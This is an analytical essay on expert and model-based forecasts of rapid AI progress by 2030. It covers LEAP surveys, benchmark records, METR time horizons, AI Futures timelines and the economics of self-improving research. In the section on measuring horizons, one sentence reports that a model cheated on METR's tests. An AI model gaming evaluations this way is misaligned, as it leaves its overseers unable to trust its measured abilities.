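Economists who study AI made up 22% of the invitation list but 35% of the final sample, and the weights correct for experience and continent but not for field. This over-representation, by itself, has little effect on the average. Suppose the AI economists' average estimate was 20% and the others' was 11%. The sample's average would be about 14%, and giving the AI economists their 22% share would lower it to 13%.

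Seeing LEAP's first results may have pushed different respondents' estimates in opposite directions, because the results were the expected shares of the panel choosing each scenario, but it is also natural to read them as probabilities. An economist who took the 22.3% for "rapid" as a probability had a reason to raise her own estimate towards 22%. One who read it correctly had a reason to lower hers, because if the panel did split 30% for slow, 48% for moderate and 22% for rapid, moderate would win easily and rapid would come last.

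The economists forecast what a panel of experts will say in 2030, and the panel could be wrong. One economist might believe there is a 10% chance that AI will really fit the rapid description best. If she expects the panel to recognise this 95% of the time, and to choose "rapid" wrongly in 5% of the other cases, her answer should be 0.1 × 95% plus 0.9 × 5%, or 14%. Another might believe the chance is 20% but expect the panel to recognise rapid progress only 60% of the time, perhaps because people get used to impressive machines, and to choose "rapid" wrongly in 2.5% of the other cases. His answer should also be 14%. The same answer can therefore come from people whose probabilities of rapid progress differ by a factor of two. Most respondents probably didn't reason this carefully and just gave their own probability of rapid progress, in which case the panel's errors don't affect their answers.

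The experts could claim pay for five to ten self-reported hours, and ten of them could win $500 for the best written explanations. None of this money depended on the accuracy of their forecasts. The prizes probably encouraged thoughtful explanations, but people can explain a poor forecast thoughtfully.

The direction of each of these distortions is unknown, which is a reason to treat the 14% as a rough figure rather than adjust it up or down by an arbitrary amount.

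### Why LEAP's economists gave 20%

LEAP's February 2026 wave is the closest thing to a second measurement. Economists' estimates should be compared by median, which makes the gap 10% against 20%, not 14% against 20%. Chance alone probably doesn't explain this 10-point gap, because a rough calculation from the number of economists and the spread of their answers suggests that who happened to take part would typically move it by about three percentage points.

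The make-up of the samples is one possible explanation. Karger and colleagues report that LEAP's economists, who all specialize in AI, had a median of 2,200 citations and that 44% of them worked at a top-50 economics institution. People who choose to study a technology may expect more of it or know more about it. This explanation would be easy to check in principle, because 24 of the 69 economists in the other survey also work on AI. If the explanation is right, their answers should be similar to those of LEAP's economists.

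Differences between the samples can't fully explain the change, though. Superforecasters have no field to specialise in, and their median also rose, from 10% to 15%. The answers for slow progress differed more strikingly. In the economists' survey, the quarter of each group that rated the slow scenario most likely gave it at least 60%. In LEAP, the cutoff for that quarter was between 30% and 40%, depending on the group. Almost no one was still fairly sure of slow progress, even among the general public.

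Timing could explain some of this. Comparing economists who answered the first survey in October with those who answered it in February would be a good test. The best available substitute is a question about AI's impact by 2040 that the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members twice, nine months apart. About 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer on the ten-point scale, while 15% went up by more than a point and 11% went down by more than a point. These changes are modest, so a doubling of the probability of rapid progress within four months would be surprising, although the questions differ enough that both could be true.

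The LEAP answers look much like expected shares of the panel's vote. Someone who is nearly certain that slow progress will win may still expect only half the panel to vote for it, so expected shares are rarely very high, and low probabilities become higher shares. For example, if a person gives "rapid" a 10% chance of winning, and expects it to get 60% of the votes if it wins and 16% if it loses, their expected share for "rapid" is about 20%. If LEAP repeated its 2025 question in February, the entire gap between the two groups of economists could come from the question's wording.

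The 20% is most likely a probability. Karger and colleagues describe the February questionnaire as an abridged version of their own, and they report the answers as probabilities. FRI had also corrected its mistake about shares two months earlier, so repeating it would have been careless. Still, anyone who relies on the gap should first check the wording that respondents saw.

Even with identical questions, the two surveys required very different amounts of work. The economists' survey took eight hours on average, while LEAP's first three questionnaires took a median of 44 minutes each. LEAP's members had also met the three scenarios before, and could have seen the published averages of 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid. People who answer quickly may stay close to numbers they remember. That would explain why the February answers cluster near those averages.

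Both groups of economists expect growth of 2.5% a year up to 2030, but their views of AI could still differ. The economists forecast growth only 1.3 percentage points higher under rapid progress than under slow progress, so moving ten points of probability from slow to rapid would add about 0.13 points to expected growth. That is too little to show up in answers that most people round to the nearest half point.

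Differences in sample and timing probably both contributed to the gap, and the bunching of the answers suggests that the format did too. The 10% and 20% estimates came from different people under different conditions, so they don't show that economists doubled their estimate over the winter. Someone who wants a single figure for economists in early 2026 has no strong reason to prefer either end of the range.

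In the spring wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members for timelines to the rapid scenario. These dates can't simply be added to the earlier series of percentages. A median year of 2035, for example, would mean that the typical member put the chance of rapid progress by the end of 2030 below 50%, but that chance could be 10% or 40%.

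## What forecasters weigh, and how their short-run forecasts have done

A forecaster can arrive at a figure like 14% without a formal model. They can start from something countable, such as a trend or the record of similar cases, and then raise or lower the number for reasons this case may be different.

### From a starting point to a percentage

Self-driving taxis are a simple example. In 2025 LEAP asked its members what share of US ride-hailing trips driverless vehicles would provide in 2030. One expert quoted in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* started with the robotaxi company Waymo, which had 1,500 cars and planned to have 3,500 by 2026. If the fleet kept growing 2.3-fold a year, it would reach 104,000 cars by the end of 2030 and provide about 18% of trips. The expert then raised this estimate because Tesla already has the factories to put perhaps five times as many cars on the road.

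Another expert argued that Waymo has to adapt its system to each region, down to individual junctions, and so expected its growth to be closer to linear. If Waymo added 2,000 cars every year, it would have 11,500 by the end of 2030, enough for about 2% of trips. Forecasts based on the same fleet differ by a factor of nine, depending on how the forecaster extrapolates its growth. The median expert forecast 20% and the median superforecaster 8%.

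The starting point can also be wrong. When LEAP's members forecast the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist, the question gave them a baseline of 2%, from an early draft of a study. A later draft put it between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The experts' median forecast of 18% for 2030 was nine times the baseline they saw but about four times the revised one. With the revised baseline, the same multiple would have produced a forecast of 37%, while the same increase in percentage points would have produced about 20%.

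The rapid scenario has no single quantity to extrapolate, so forecasters have to choose one. One expert who expected fast progress used METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks AI can complete. The expert interpreted METR's results as a four- to tenfold increase in that length each year, which would have AI doing weeks or months of work by the late 2020s. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) makes a similar projection with a growth rate near the low end of that range. It assumes a doubling about every 170 days, or about 4.4-fold growth a year, and projects that AI will complete two-week tasks half the time from around the start of 2028.

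One expert who expected slow progress compared AI to self-driving cars. After more than 15 years of research and more than $100 billion, companies are still expanding robotaxi services that work only in limited conditions. On this view, AI can do parts of a job impressively well long before it can do the whole job reliably.

To turn either argument into a percentage, a forecaster has to judge how far it applies to the rest of the scenario. Suppose she gives a 50% chance that AI will outdo every freelance programmer by 2030. If it does, she gives a 50% chance that science and office work will have advanced nearly as far, and if that happens too, a 60% chance that robots will be good enough for the panel to choose "rapid". Multiplying the three gives 15%. Had she said 70% each time, the result would be 34%. Few respondents probably write out their reasoning like this, but the example shows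 that modest differences in judgment can more than double the answer.

### What people wrote to explain their forecasts

LEAP collects written explanations along with forecasts, and its first three waves produced 1.7 million words. The public wrote about two thirds of them, and experts and superforecasters wrote a little over 600,000. The experts' explanations averaged 92 words. A quarter of them exceeded 100 words, compared with 47% of the superforecasters', so superforecasters wrote a disproportionately large share of the text.

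The LEAP researchers compared the explanations behind high forecasts with those behind low ones. People who thought the rapid scenario likely typically pointed to the steady gains from larger models, more data and more computing power. Many added that AI might speed up its own development. People who expected slow progress often thought that reaching the rapid scenario would require a new kind of system, beyond today's language models. They also cited shortages of training data and the cost of computing and especially energy, and doubted that AI would become reliable enough. Some people who expected rapid progress thought that spending by companies and governments would overcome the shortages.

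Robotics was the limitation that people agreed on most. Many slow-progress forecasters raised it, and most of those who expected moderate progress acknowledged it.

Experts sometimes cite the same evidence for opposite conclusions. One thought the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release gave no reason to expect rapid progress over the next five. Another called the progress of the last three years immense and saw it as a reason to expect rapid progress. More information about the recent past would probably not resolve their disagreement.

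The researchers describe how common each reason was with phrases such as "many" and "a common sentiment" rather than counts. Readers therefore can't tell what percentage of slow-progress forecasters mentioned energy, or whether economists mentioned it more often than computer scientists.

The researchers compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs, on every question where a higher answer clearly means more or less progress. They found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. Each group is small, so the comparisons could have missed real differences, but knowing an expert's profession evidently doesn't help much in guessing their forecast. Superforecasters differed a little more from the experts, expecting less progress in 26% of forecasts and more in 4%, with no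 detectable difference in the rest.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its summary of that survey round doesn't include their answers. The closest published material is a list of nine barriers to AI adoption, which the researchers compiled in 2025 from members' suggestions. It includes unreliable output, high costs, poor data, restrictive regulation, cultural resistance and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing workplaces.

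Only some of those barriers should affect the probability of the rapid scenario. A capability counts only if it is cheap and reliable enough, so an economist who expects AI to keep producing false information has a good reason to go below 14%. Expecting office workers to resist using AI is a good reason only if the resistance would also slow AI development.

### Why a common reason may carry little weight

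A reason's weight is how much the forecast would change without it, not how many people mention it. If almost everyone thinks that robots will lag, that belief may lower their estimates by ten percentage points, but it explains little of the difference between a 5% forecast and a 40% one.

People may also settle on a number first and look for reasons afterwards. LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of seven famous mathematical problems. Among members who thought this likely, the reason given most often was a remark by the head of Google DeepMind in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one. Members with low forecasts mostly didn't mention it. We can't tell from the written explanations whether the remark persuaded the first group or whether they remembered it because it suited what they already believed.

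Karger and colleagues had respondents divide 100 points among five areas of capability according to how much each would matter for the economy. These points need not match the weight each area gets in a respondent's forecast of AI progress. An economist could give robotics only five points because she thinks most of the gains will come from office work. She could still lower her probability of rapid progress a great deal because the rapid scenario includes capable robots.

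Properly measuring how much weight forecasters give to each kind of evidence would take an experiment. Researchers could record everyone's probability of rapid progress, then show randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the world in 2027. In some descriptions AI would finish month-long software projects, and in others it would still fail at them. The researchers would vary household robots and electricity supplies separately, because if every description with better robots also had better software, they couldn't tell which had changed people's minds. Because the groups would be random, a difference between their new probabilities would measure the effect of the evidence.

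METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, did part of this by asking for conditional forecasts. Experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple, then estimated it again assuming that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. Both groups raised their estimates, to medians of 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. But they agreed that AI beating humans on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, would give them little new information, because many already expected it by 2027.

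Evidence that a forecaster already expects can't change her estimate much. Suppose she gives an event a 15% chance and is 90% sure that AI will pass a certain test first. Even if she thinks the event can't happen without a pass, a pass can raise her estimate only to about 17% (15% divided by 0.9).

METR's pilot leaves some uncertainty about how forecasters weigh evidence. The month-long projects may differ from the RE-Bench tasks in more than length, and people don't always change their minds as they say they would. The forecasts were also about faster AI research, which is only one possible route to the rapid scenario.

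### How the short-run forecasts turned out

Until forecasts for 2030 can be checked, forecasters can be judged on shorter-run questions. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this since the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which took place before ChatGPT's release. The tournament lasted four months and involved 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, with rewards designed to encourage accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up some of the results with the institute.

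The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). One LEAP expert recalled that the best MATH score rose from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023 and 90% in 2024.

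The tournament's forecasts of the inputs were also cautious. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares them with the assumptions in a model by Epoch, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6% to 11% a year, and the experts by 6% to 20%. Epoch assumed 34% to 91%. Over six years, growth of 11% a year doesn't quite double spending, while growth of 34% multiplies it by almost six. The superforecasters' range also implied that algorithms would become 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient each year, compared with 1.6 to 4.5 times in Epoch's model. Epoch's figures were also estimates, so the gap doesn't prove that the forecasters were wrong. But people who expect spending and efficiency to grow this slowly will naturally expect slow gains on tests.

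LEAP's own record is short because the panel is new. Three of its questions have had informative results so far.

| Question | Median expert forecast | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems), best score by the end of 2025 | 31% | 29% by August 2025, up from 19% in April |
| LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (difficult programming problems), best score in 2026 | 14% | 33% on one problem set soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
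| Longest software task that AI completes with 80% success, by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |

The programming result is the most dramatic, since OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took only weeks to reach 33%, the experts' median forecast for the end of 2030. However, a reader pointed out in a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's post that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best models before it had solved one each, and three different problems between them. With so few problems, each correct answer adds almost seven percentage points. A rough 95% range for GPT-5.2's success rate on problems of this kind is 15% to 58%, so even the bottom of the range is slightly above the experts' short-run forecast.

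The question's rules also favoured high scores. The benchmark's organisers replace the problems regularly, and the question counts the best score on any set, so a model that does unusually well on one easy set keeps that score even if it does worse on the next. Forecasters who were thinking of a typical score would have answered too low even if they had judged the technology correctly. But a quarter of the superforecasters did expect much higher scores, predicting at least 60% by 2030.

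The median superforecaster predicted a time horizon of 3.5 hours, and the median member of the public predicted 3 hours. METR's May result had already passed the public's figure. The record needs to rise by only about a tenth in the remaining seven and a half months to reach the experts' forecast, so that forecast will very probably turn out to be too low.

When the same wave of the survey opened, the longest task was 1.5 hours, so reaching 3.4 hours by December meant doubling about every seven months. But the median expert didn't expect eight-hour tasks until 2030, which means one doubling every two and a half to three years after 2026. The two medians may come from different experts, but many experts seem to have expected the trend to continue for a few months and then slow quickly. That could still happen, but if it doesn't, their longer forecasts will miss by much more than their short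 ones.

Someone who follows the trend closely can also forecast too low. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, scores predictions that its author made that January. At the time, the longest software tasks that AI could complete half the time were about five hours long. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and the author raised that to 24 because progress might have sped up. By early March, the forecast already seemed clearly too conservative. The author had also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal during 2026. By the summer that prediction seemed to have failed too, though the author found the case more ambiguous on closer inspection.

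Forecasts by company leaders have missed in the other direction. Anthropic's chief executive predicted that AI would do 90% of coding within six months, a forecast one LEAP expert called a "fantastic dud." Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. LEAP's experts had such misses in mind when they discounted what AI companies said, but that distrust doesn't explain why they also expected progress to fall short of the measured trends.

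### Whether the misses justify a higher figure for 2030

Experts have repeatedly underestimated benchmark results, so their 14% estimate for the rapid scenario may be too low as well. Most of their errors from 2022 to 2026 were underestimates, and superforecasters with excellent records in geopolitics made them too. The rapid scenario also includes software.

But benchmark scores can overstate how well AI does real work. SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI can fix faults in real software. METR found that the people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests, according to a reader's comment on the blog of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress. When the maintainers' judgment replaced the automatic grader, the length of task that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could handle fell from about 50 minutes to about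 8.

The drop from 50 minutes to 8 is a little over two and a half doublings, and its importance depends on whether useful ability grows as fast as test scores. If both double every 170 days, useful ability lags by about 15 months, and the kind of work that passes the tests in early 2027 will satisfy maintainers by mid-2028. That delay could matter a good deal for a 2030 deadline but wouldn't rule the scenario out. If AI companies improve mainly what automatic graders can check, the lag will grow, and high scores will be a weaker sign of useful ability each year. One model's results on one test can't show which of these is happening. Maintainers also reject plenty of human work, so part of the gap may have nothing to do with AI.

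The choice of benchmarks can also exaggerate the forecasters' errors. Researchers prefer to ask about tests that current systems mostly fail, and AI companies like to compete on the same tests. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate (AI comes close to the maximum score) within two years of their release, and that companies' training data sometimes contains the test material. Physical tasks such as fixing the plumbing in an unfamiliar house have no popular leaderboard, so an expert could be badly wrong about every leaderboard and still be about right about robots.

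In the earlier example, the forecaster reached 15% by multiplying 50%, 50% and 60%. If she raises the first number to 80% because of the results on software, she gets 24%. Even certainty about software would take her only to 30%, because she still doubts that science, office work and robots will keep up. Someone who thinks the misses show that forecasters generally underestimate AI would raise all three numbers, and raising each by ten percentage points gives about 25%.

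So the record gives forecasters reason to raise their estimates somewhat, especially if they gave a low figure because they expected slow progress in software. But a programming score more than double the forecast doesn't by itself justify at least doubling the 14% estimate.

A better test would compare individuals, and the LEAP researchers plan to check whether people who do well on short-run questions give different long-run forecasts. They have already tried something similar with 832 members of the public, whom they split into a more accurate and a less accurate half based on 24 earlier questions about topics such as the weather and share prices. Across 68 forecasts about AI, the more accurate half expected less progress in 28% of cases and more in 22%, with no detectable difference in the rest. Skill at forecasting the weather and share prices evidently doesn't make someone more or less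 optimistic about AI, but skill at forecasting AI might. If the LEAP members who came closest on FrontierMath and time horizons gave the rapid scenario 25%, and those who were furthest off gave it 10%, that would be a much stronger argument for raising the average than the missed benchmarks are.

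## Forecasts calculated from explicit models

Unlike most survey respondents, some forecasters write down every step of their calculation. They choose a measured quantity, assume a growth rate, decide what level would count as the event they are forecasting, and calculate when the quantity will reach that level. Anyone who disagrees can change one number and see how far the date moves.

The AI Futures Project revises a forecast of this kind every few months. The forecast's main milestone is the automated coder, an AI system so good that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

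### How METR measures a time horizon

The project originally calculated its date from METR's time horizons, which give task lengths in skilled-human working time. AI systems succeed less often as the tasks get longer, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. If *t* is the time a person needs, the curve is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls. For a task of length *h* the formula gives 1/2, or 50%.

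In April 2026 the longest horizons on METR's chart were about 12 hours at 50% success and an hour and a half at 80%. If one system held both records, *b* would be about two thirds, and the curve would put its 99% horizon at less than a minute. The 99% figure is unreliable because, as METR (2026) points out in a January note on the method's limitations, a curve with only two adjustable numbers can't fit the easiest and hardest tasks separately. A system that improves only on very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the whole curve flattens.

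Long horizons are also hard to measure. To find the 50% point, METR needs both tasks that a system usually completes and tasks it usually fails. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR therefore put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 8.5 hours to 55. The 12-hour figure is for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and the newsletter Understanding AI gives its interval as 5 to 66 hours. In June, METR couldn't produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated on the tests.

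On 20 November, METR published new measurements that added much longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but AI systems do worse on work that requires judgment. When METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Extrapolated horizons are therefore most informative about work that a computer can check, but the rapid scenario also requires AI to run companies and speed up science.

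### Extrapolating to a year of work

Suppose an automated coder needs a time horizon of 2,000 hours, about one person's working year. Going from 12 hours to 2,000 takes a 167-fold increase, or about 7.4 doublings.

The date then depends on how long a doubling takes. METR (2026) lowered its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89 when it revised its task set in January. AI Futures assumes four months or slightly more, and METR's older estimate of the long-run doubling time was seven months. The table starts in February 2026 and also shows the results if the system must succeed 80% of the time.

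| Doubling time | 2,000 hours at 50% success, starting from 12 hours | 2,000 hours at 80% success, starting from 1.5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Late 2027 | Summer 2028 |
| 4 months | Mid-2028 | Summer 2029 |
| 7 months | Mid-2030 | Early 2032 |

The stricter requirement adds three doublings, which delays the date by nine months at the fastest rate and by 21 months at the slowest. At the slowest rate, that delay pushes the date past the end of 2030. Starting instead from Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes makes the date for a four-month doubling time only a few months earlier.

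Errors in the starting point matter less than the choice of doubling time, but they aren't negligible. The date calculated with a four-month doubling time would be five months later if Opus 4.6's true 50% horizon was 5 hours, and ten months earlier if it was 66 hours.

Doublings may not be equally difficult, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, while outside that range difficulty rises roughly as METR assumed. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading systems were still partly in the easy range in 2024, so a trend line that starts there includes some easy doublings. But later systems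 have kept up the fast pace at lengths where Fithian's correction matters little, so his finding is a reason to be cautious about the 89-day doubling time but not to return to the seven-month one.

The trend could also slow because of limits on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after the January revision, attributes the recent speed to this method. AI companies have been giving it a growing share of their computing power, but they can't keep raising that share once it is already large, so the post predicts slower growth from 2026 or 2027. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, consider a plateau, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration all plausible before 2030.

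### What the AI Futures model adds

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group now expected less help from AI in the years before full automation. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) partly reversed this shift. Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% horizon he required of an automated coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The lower requirement alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

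In the table, Kokotajlo's two settings give a date in the summer of 2029, a year later than his median. Accelerating growth could explain a gap of that size. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the 10.4 doublings needed at 80% success would take 27 months instead of 42 and end in the spring of 2028. How much acceleration to expect is one of forecasters' biggest disagreements.

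In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reduced their reliance on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they call it unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the quantity they expect to grow exponentially is uplift minus 1.

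Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2 and assumed that its excess over 1 doubles every five months and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. His starting value is a compromise between an Anthropic staff survey that averaged 4 and a METR study that found 1.04 to 1.2. Starting from 1.04, which he regards as roughly the lowest possible value, moves the date to spring 2030.

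A commenter on the post objected that even an enormous speed-up doesn't show that AI can work without the people it speeds up. This is a fair criticism of the simple extrapolation, but the full model partly addresses it by treating coding as a collection of tasks of varying difficulty. AI takes over more of these tasks as it improves, and it becomes an automated coder when it can do them all. The model still depends on a guess about how many very difficult tasks there are.

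Revenue provides a third way to set the date. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The forecast extends that relationship until revenue reaches the level expected of a company that has just built an automated coder. Anthropic's revenue has been growing tenfold a year, but the forecast assumes current growth of five- to sevenfold to allow for an expected slowdown. Revenue is a weaker guide than uplift, since it also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company reserves for its customers.

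The methods based on horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three independent teams, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the forecasters may have subconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had seen the simple uplift results before he set his own uplift values.

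After calculating a date for the automated coder, the model simulates what follows. Faster coding speeds up AI research, which produces better systems that speed up research further. An August update to the model slowed this loop slightly, because a company has to train a new system before it benefits from a new method.

Brendan Halstead gives the clearest published probability for 2030. His version of the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought these figures too confident and lowered them to 60% and 80%. All the August forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, so they leave out government intervention and voluntary pauses.

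### Grading reality against AI 2027

The same group also published a prediction that can be checked against events. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario of the coming years in which AI automates coding and then AI research. When it was published, the group considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

In April 2026 the authors used a pace of roughly 65% of the scenario's. By August they estimated 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they counted and how they combined them. They convert a pace into a date by dividing the scenario's timeline by it. In the scenario, an automated coder arrives about 1.75 years after publication in April 2025. At 75% of the scenario's pace, it would take 2.33 years and arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would take 2.9 years and arrive in early 2028.

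The percentage covers only numerical predictions. It leaves out the prediction that China would have consolidated its AI projects under the state by now, which apparently hasn't happened. The authors also think AI companies' security is worse than in the scenario. Their largest numerical error was about how prominent AI would be in the public mind. They removed some older predictions from the August comparison, so the increase since April isn't entirely due to faster progress.

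Even a perfect score up to August would be limited evidence about what comes next. The scenario depends on AI research speeding up sharply in 2027. A forecaster who expected the same progress until 2026 but no acceleration afterwards would have scored just as well.

### Models that start from computing power

An older family of models starts with the computing power used to train AI. Sarma and colleagues report that such models typically put AGI in the 2030s. The main quantity in these models is effective compute, which grows as training compute increases and algorithms improve.

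If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. If automating most cognitive work takes 10,000 times the effective compute available at the end of 2026, effective compute reaches that threshold in 3.7 years, in the autumn of 2030. If shortages of chips or power cut the growth of training compute to twofold a year, it reaches the threshold in 5.1 years, after the 2030 deadline. A threshold 100 times higher would have a similar effect, adding almost two years at the original growth rate.

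Unlike growth in computing power, the threshold has not been observed. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, an influential early example, deals with this partly by treating automation as gradual. AI takes over a growing share of cognitive tasks as effective compute rises, rather than all of them at one threshold, and speeds up further research along the way. Epoch AI's later integrated model, GATE, adds a whole economy. Automation raises output, and investors put some of the additional output into more chips and research, so funding for the next system depends partly on how useful the last one was.

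The AI Futures model also uses effective compute internally. Horizons, uplift and revenue are different ways to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. The AI Futures Project is uneasy about this measure because companies now improve their systems in several ways besides larger training runs, and a single number for training compute captures those improvements less and less well.

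### When research speeds itself up

AI that helps with research brings later milestones closer, but that doesn't guarantee that progress will keep accelerating. The condition for continued acceleration is a subject of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026). A standard equation from growth economics shows the main idea. Let *S* be the efficiency of AI software and *R* the research effort spent on improving it. Leaving out a constant,

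growth rate of *S* = *R*^λ / *S*^β

The exponent λ (lambda) is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements become harder to find.

If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* grows in proportion to *S*. The growth rate becomes *S*^(λ − β). Each doubling of efficiency then takes less time than the one before if λ is larger than β, and more time if λ is smaller, even though AI does all the research.

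If λ = 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months, then with β = 0.5 the next two take 8.5 and 6 months, and the equation implies infinitely many doublings within 41 months of the start. Physical limits would end this acceleration long before that, but progress could be very fast until they did. If β = 1.5 instead, progress slows, and the next two doublings take 17 and 24 months.

Researchers also need chips for experiments, which makes the condition harder to meet. If twice as many AI researchers with the same chips produce only 1.4 times the research effort, because they have to queue for experiments, then *R* grows with the square root of *S*, and λ/2 has to exceed β for an explosion. The case with β = 0.5, which was explosive without this constraint, then gives steady growth, with a doubling every 12 months. Fairly small changes in these assumptions separate an explosion from a slowdown,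 and the historical data come mostly from years in which people did nearly all the research.

### The November revision

On 5 November METR published an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The company's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

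Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is the baseline of 1 plus 80% of the additional 0.9 (roughly 0.7). That would be a bigger change than making every researcher 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on chips. If progress rose with the square root of labour, for example, a speedup of 1.7 times would take almost three times the labour.

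In August even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November. The forecasters mostly treated the surprise as evidence against their model, although they couldn't establish what was wrong with it. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The date was later when the simulations also had to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May. Most of the simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

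| Forecast made | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Medians of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030 (Halstead) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 (all authors) |
| November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 (range across authors) |

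These dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also depend heavily on one uncertain measurement, the increase in pace. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true increase were anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. If it were 1.3-fold and AI still accounted for 80% of the increase, the speed-up from AI would be only about 1.24-fold. Outsiders can't easily narrow that range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

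Others who followed the report have changed their forecasts less. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thinks some people are overreacting to news they should have expected.

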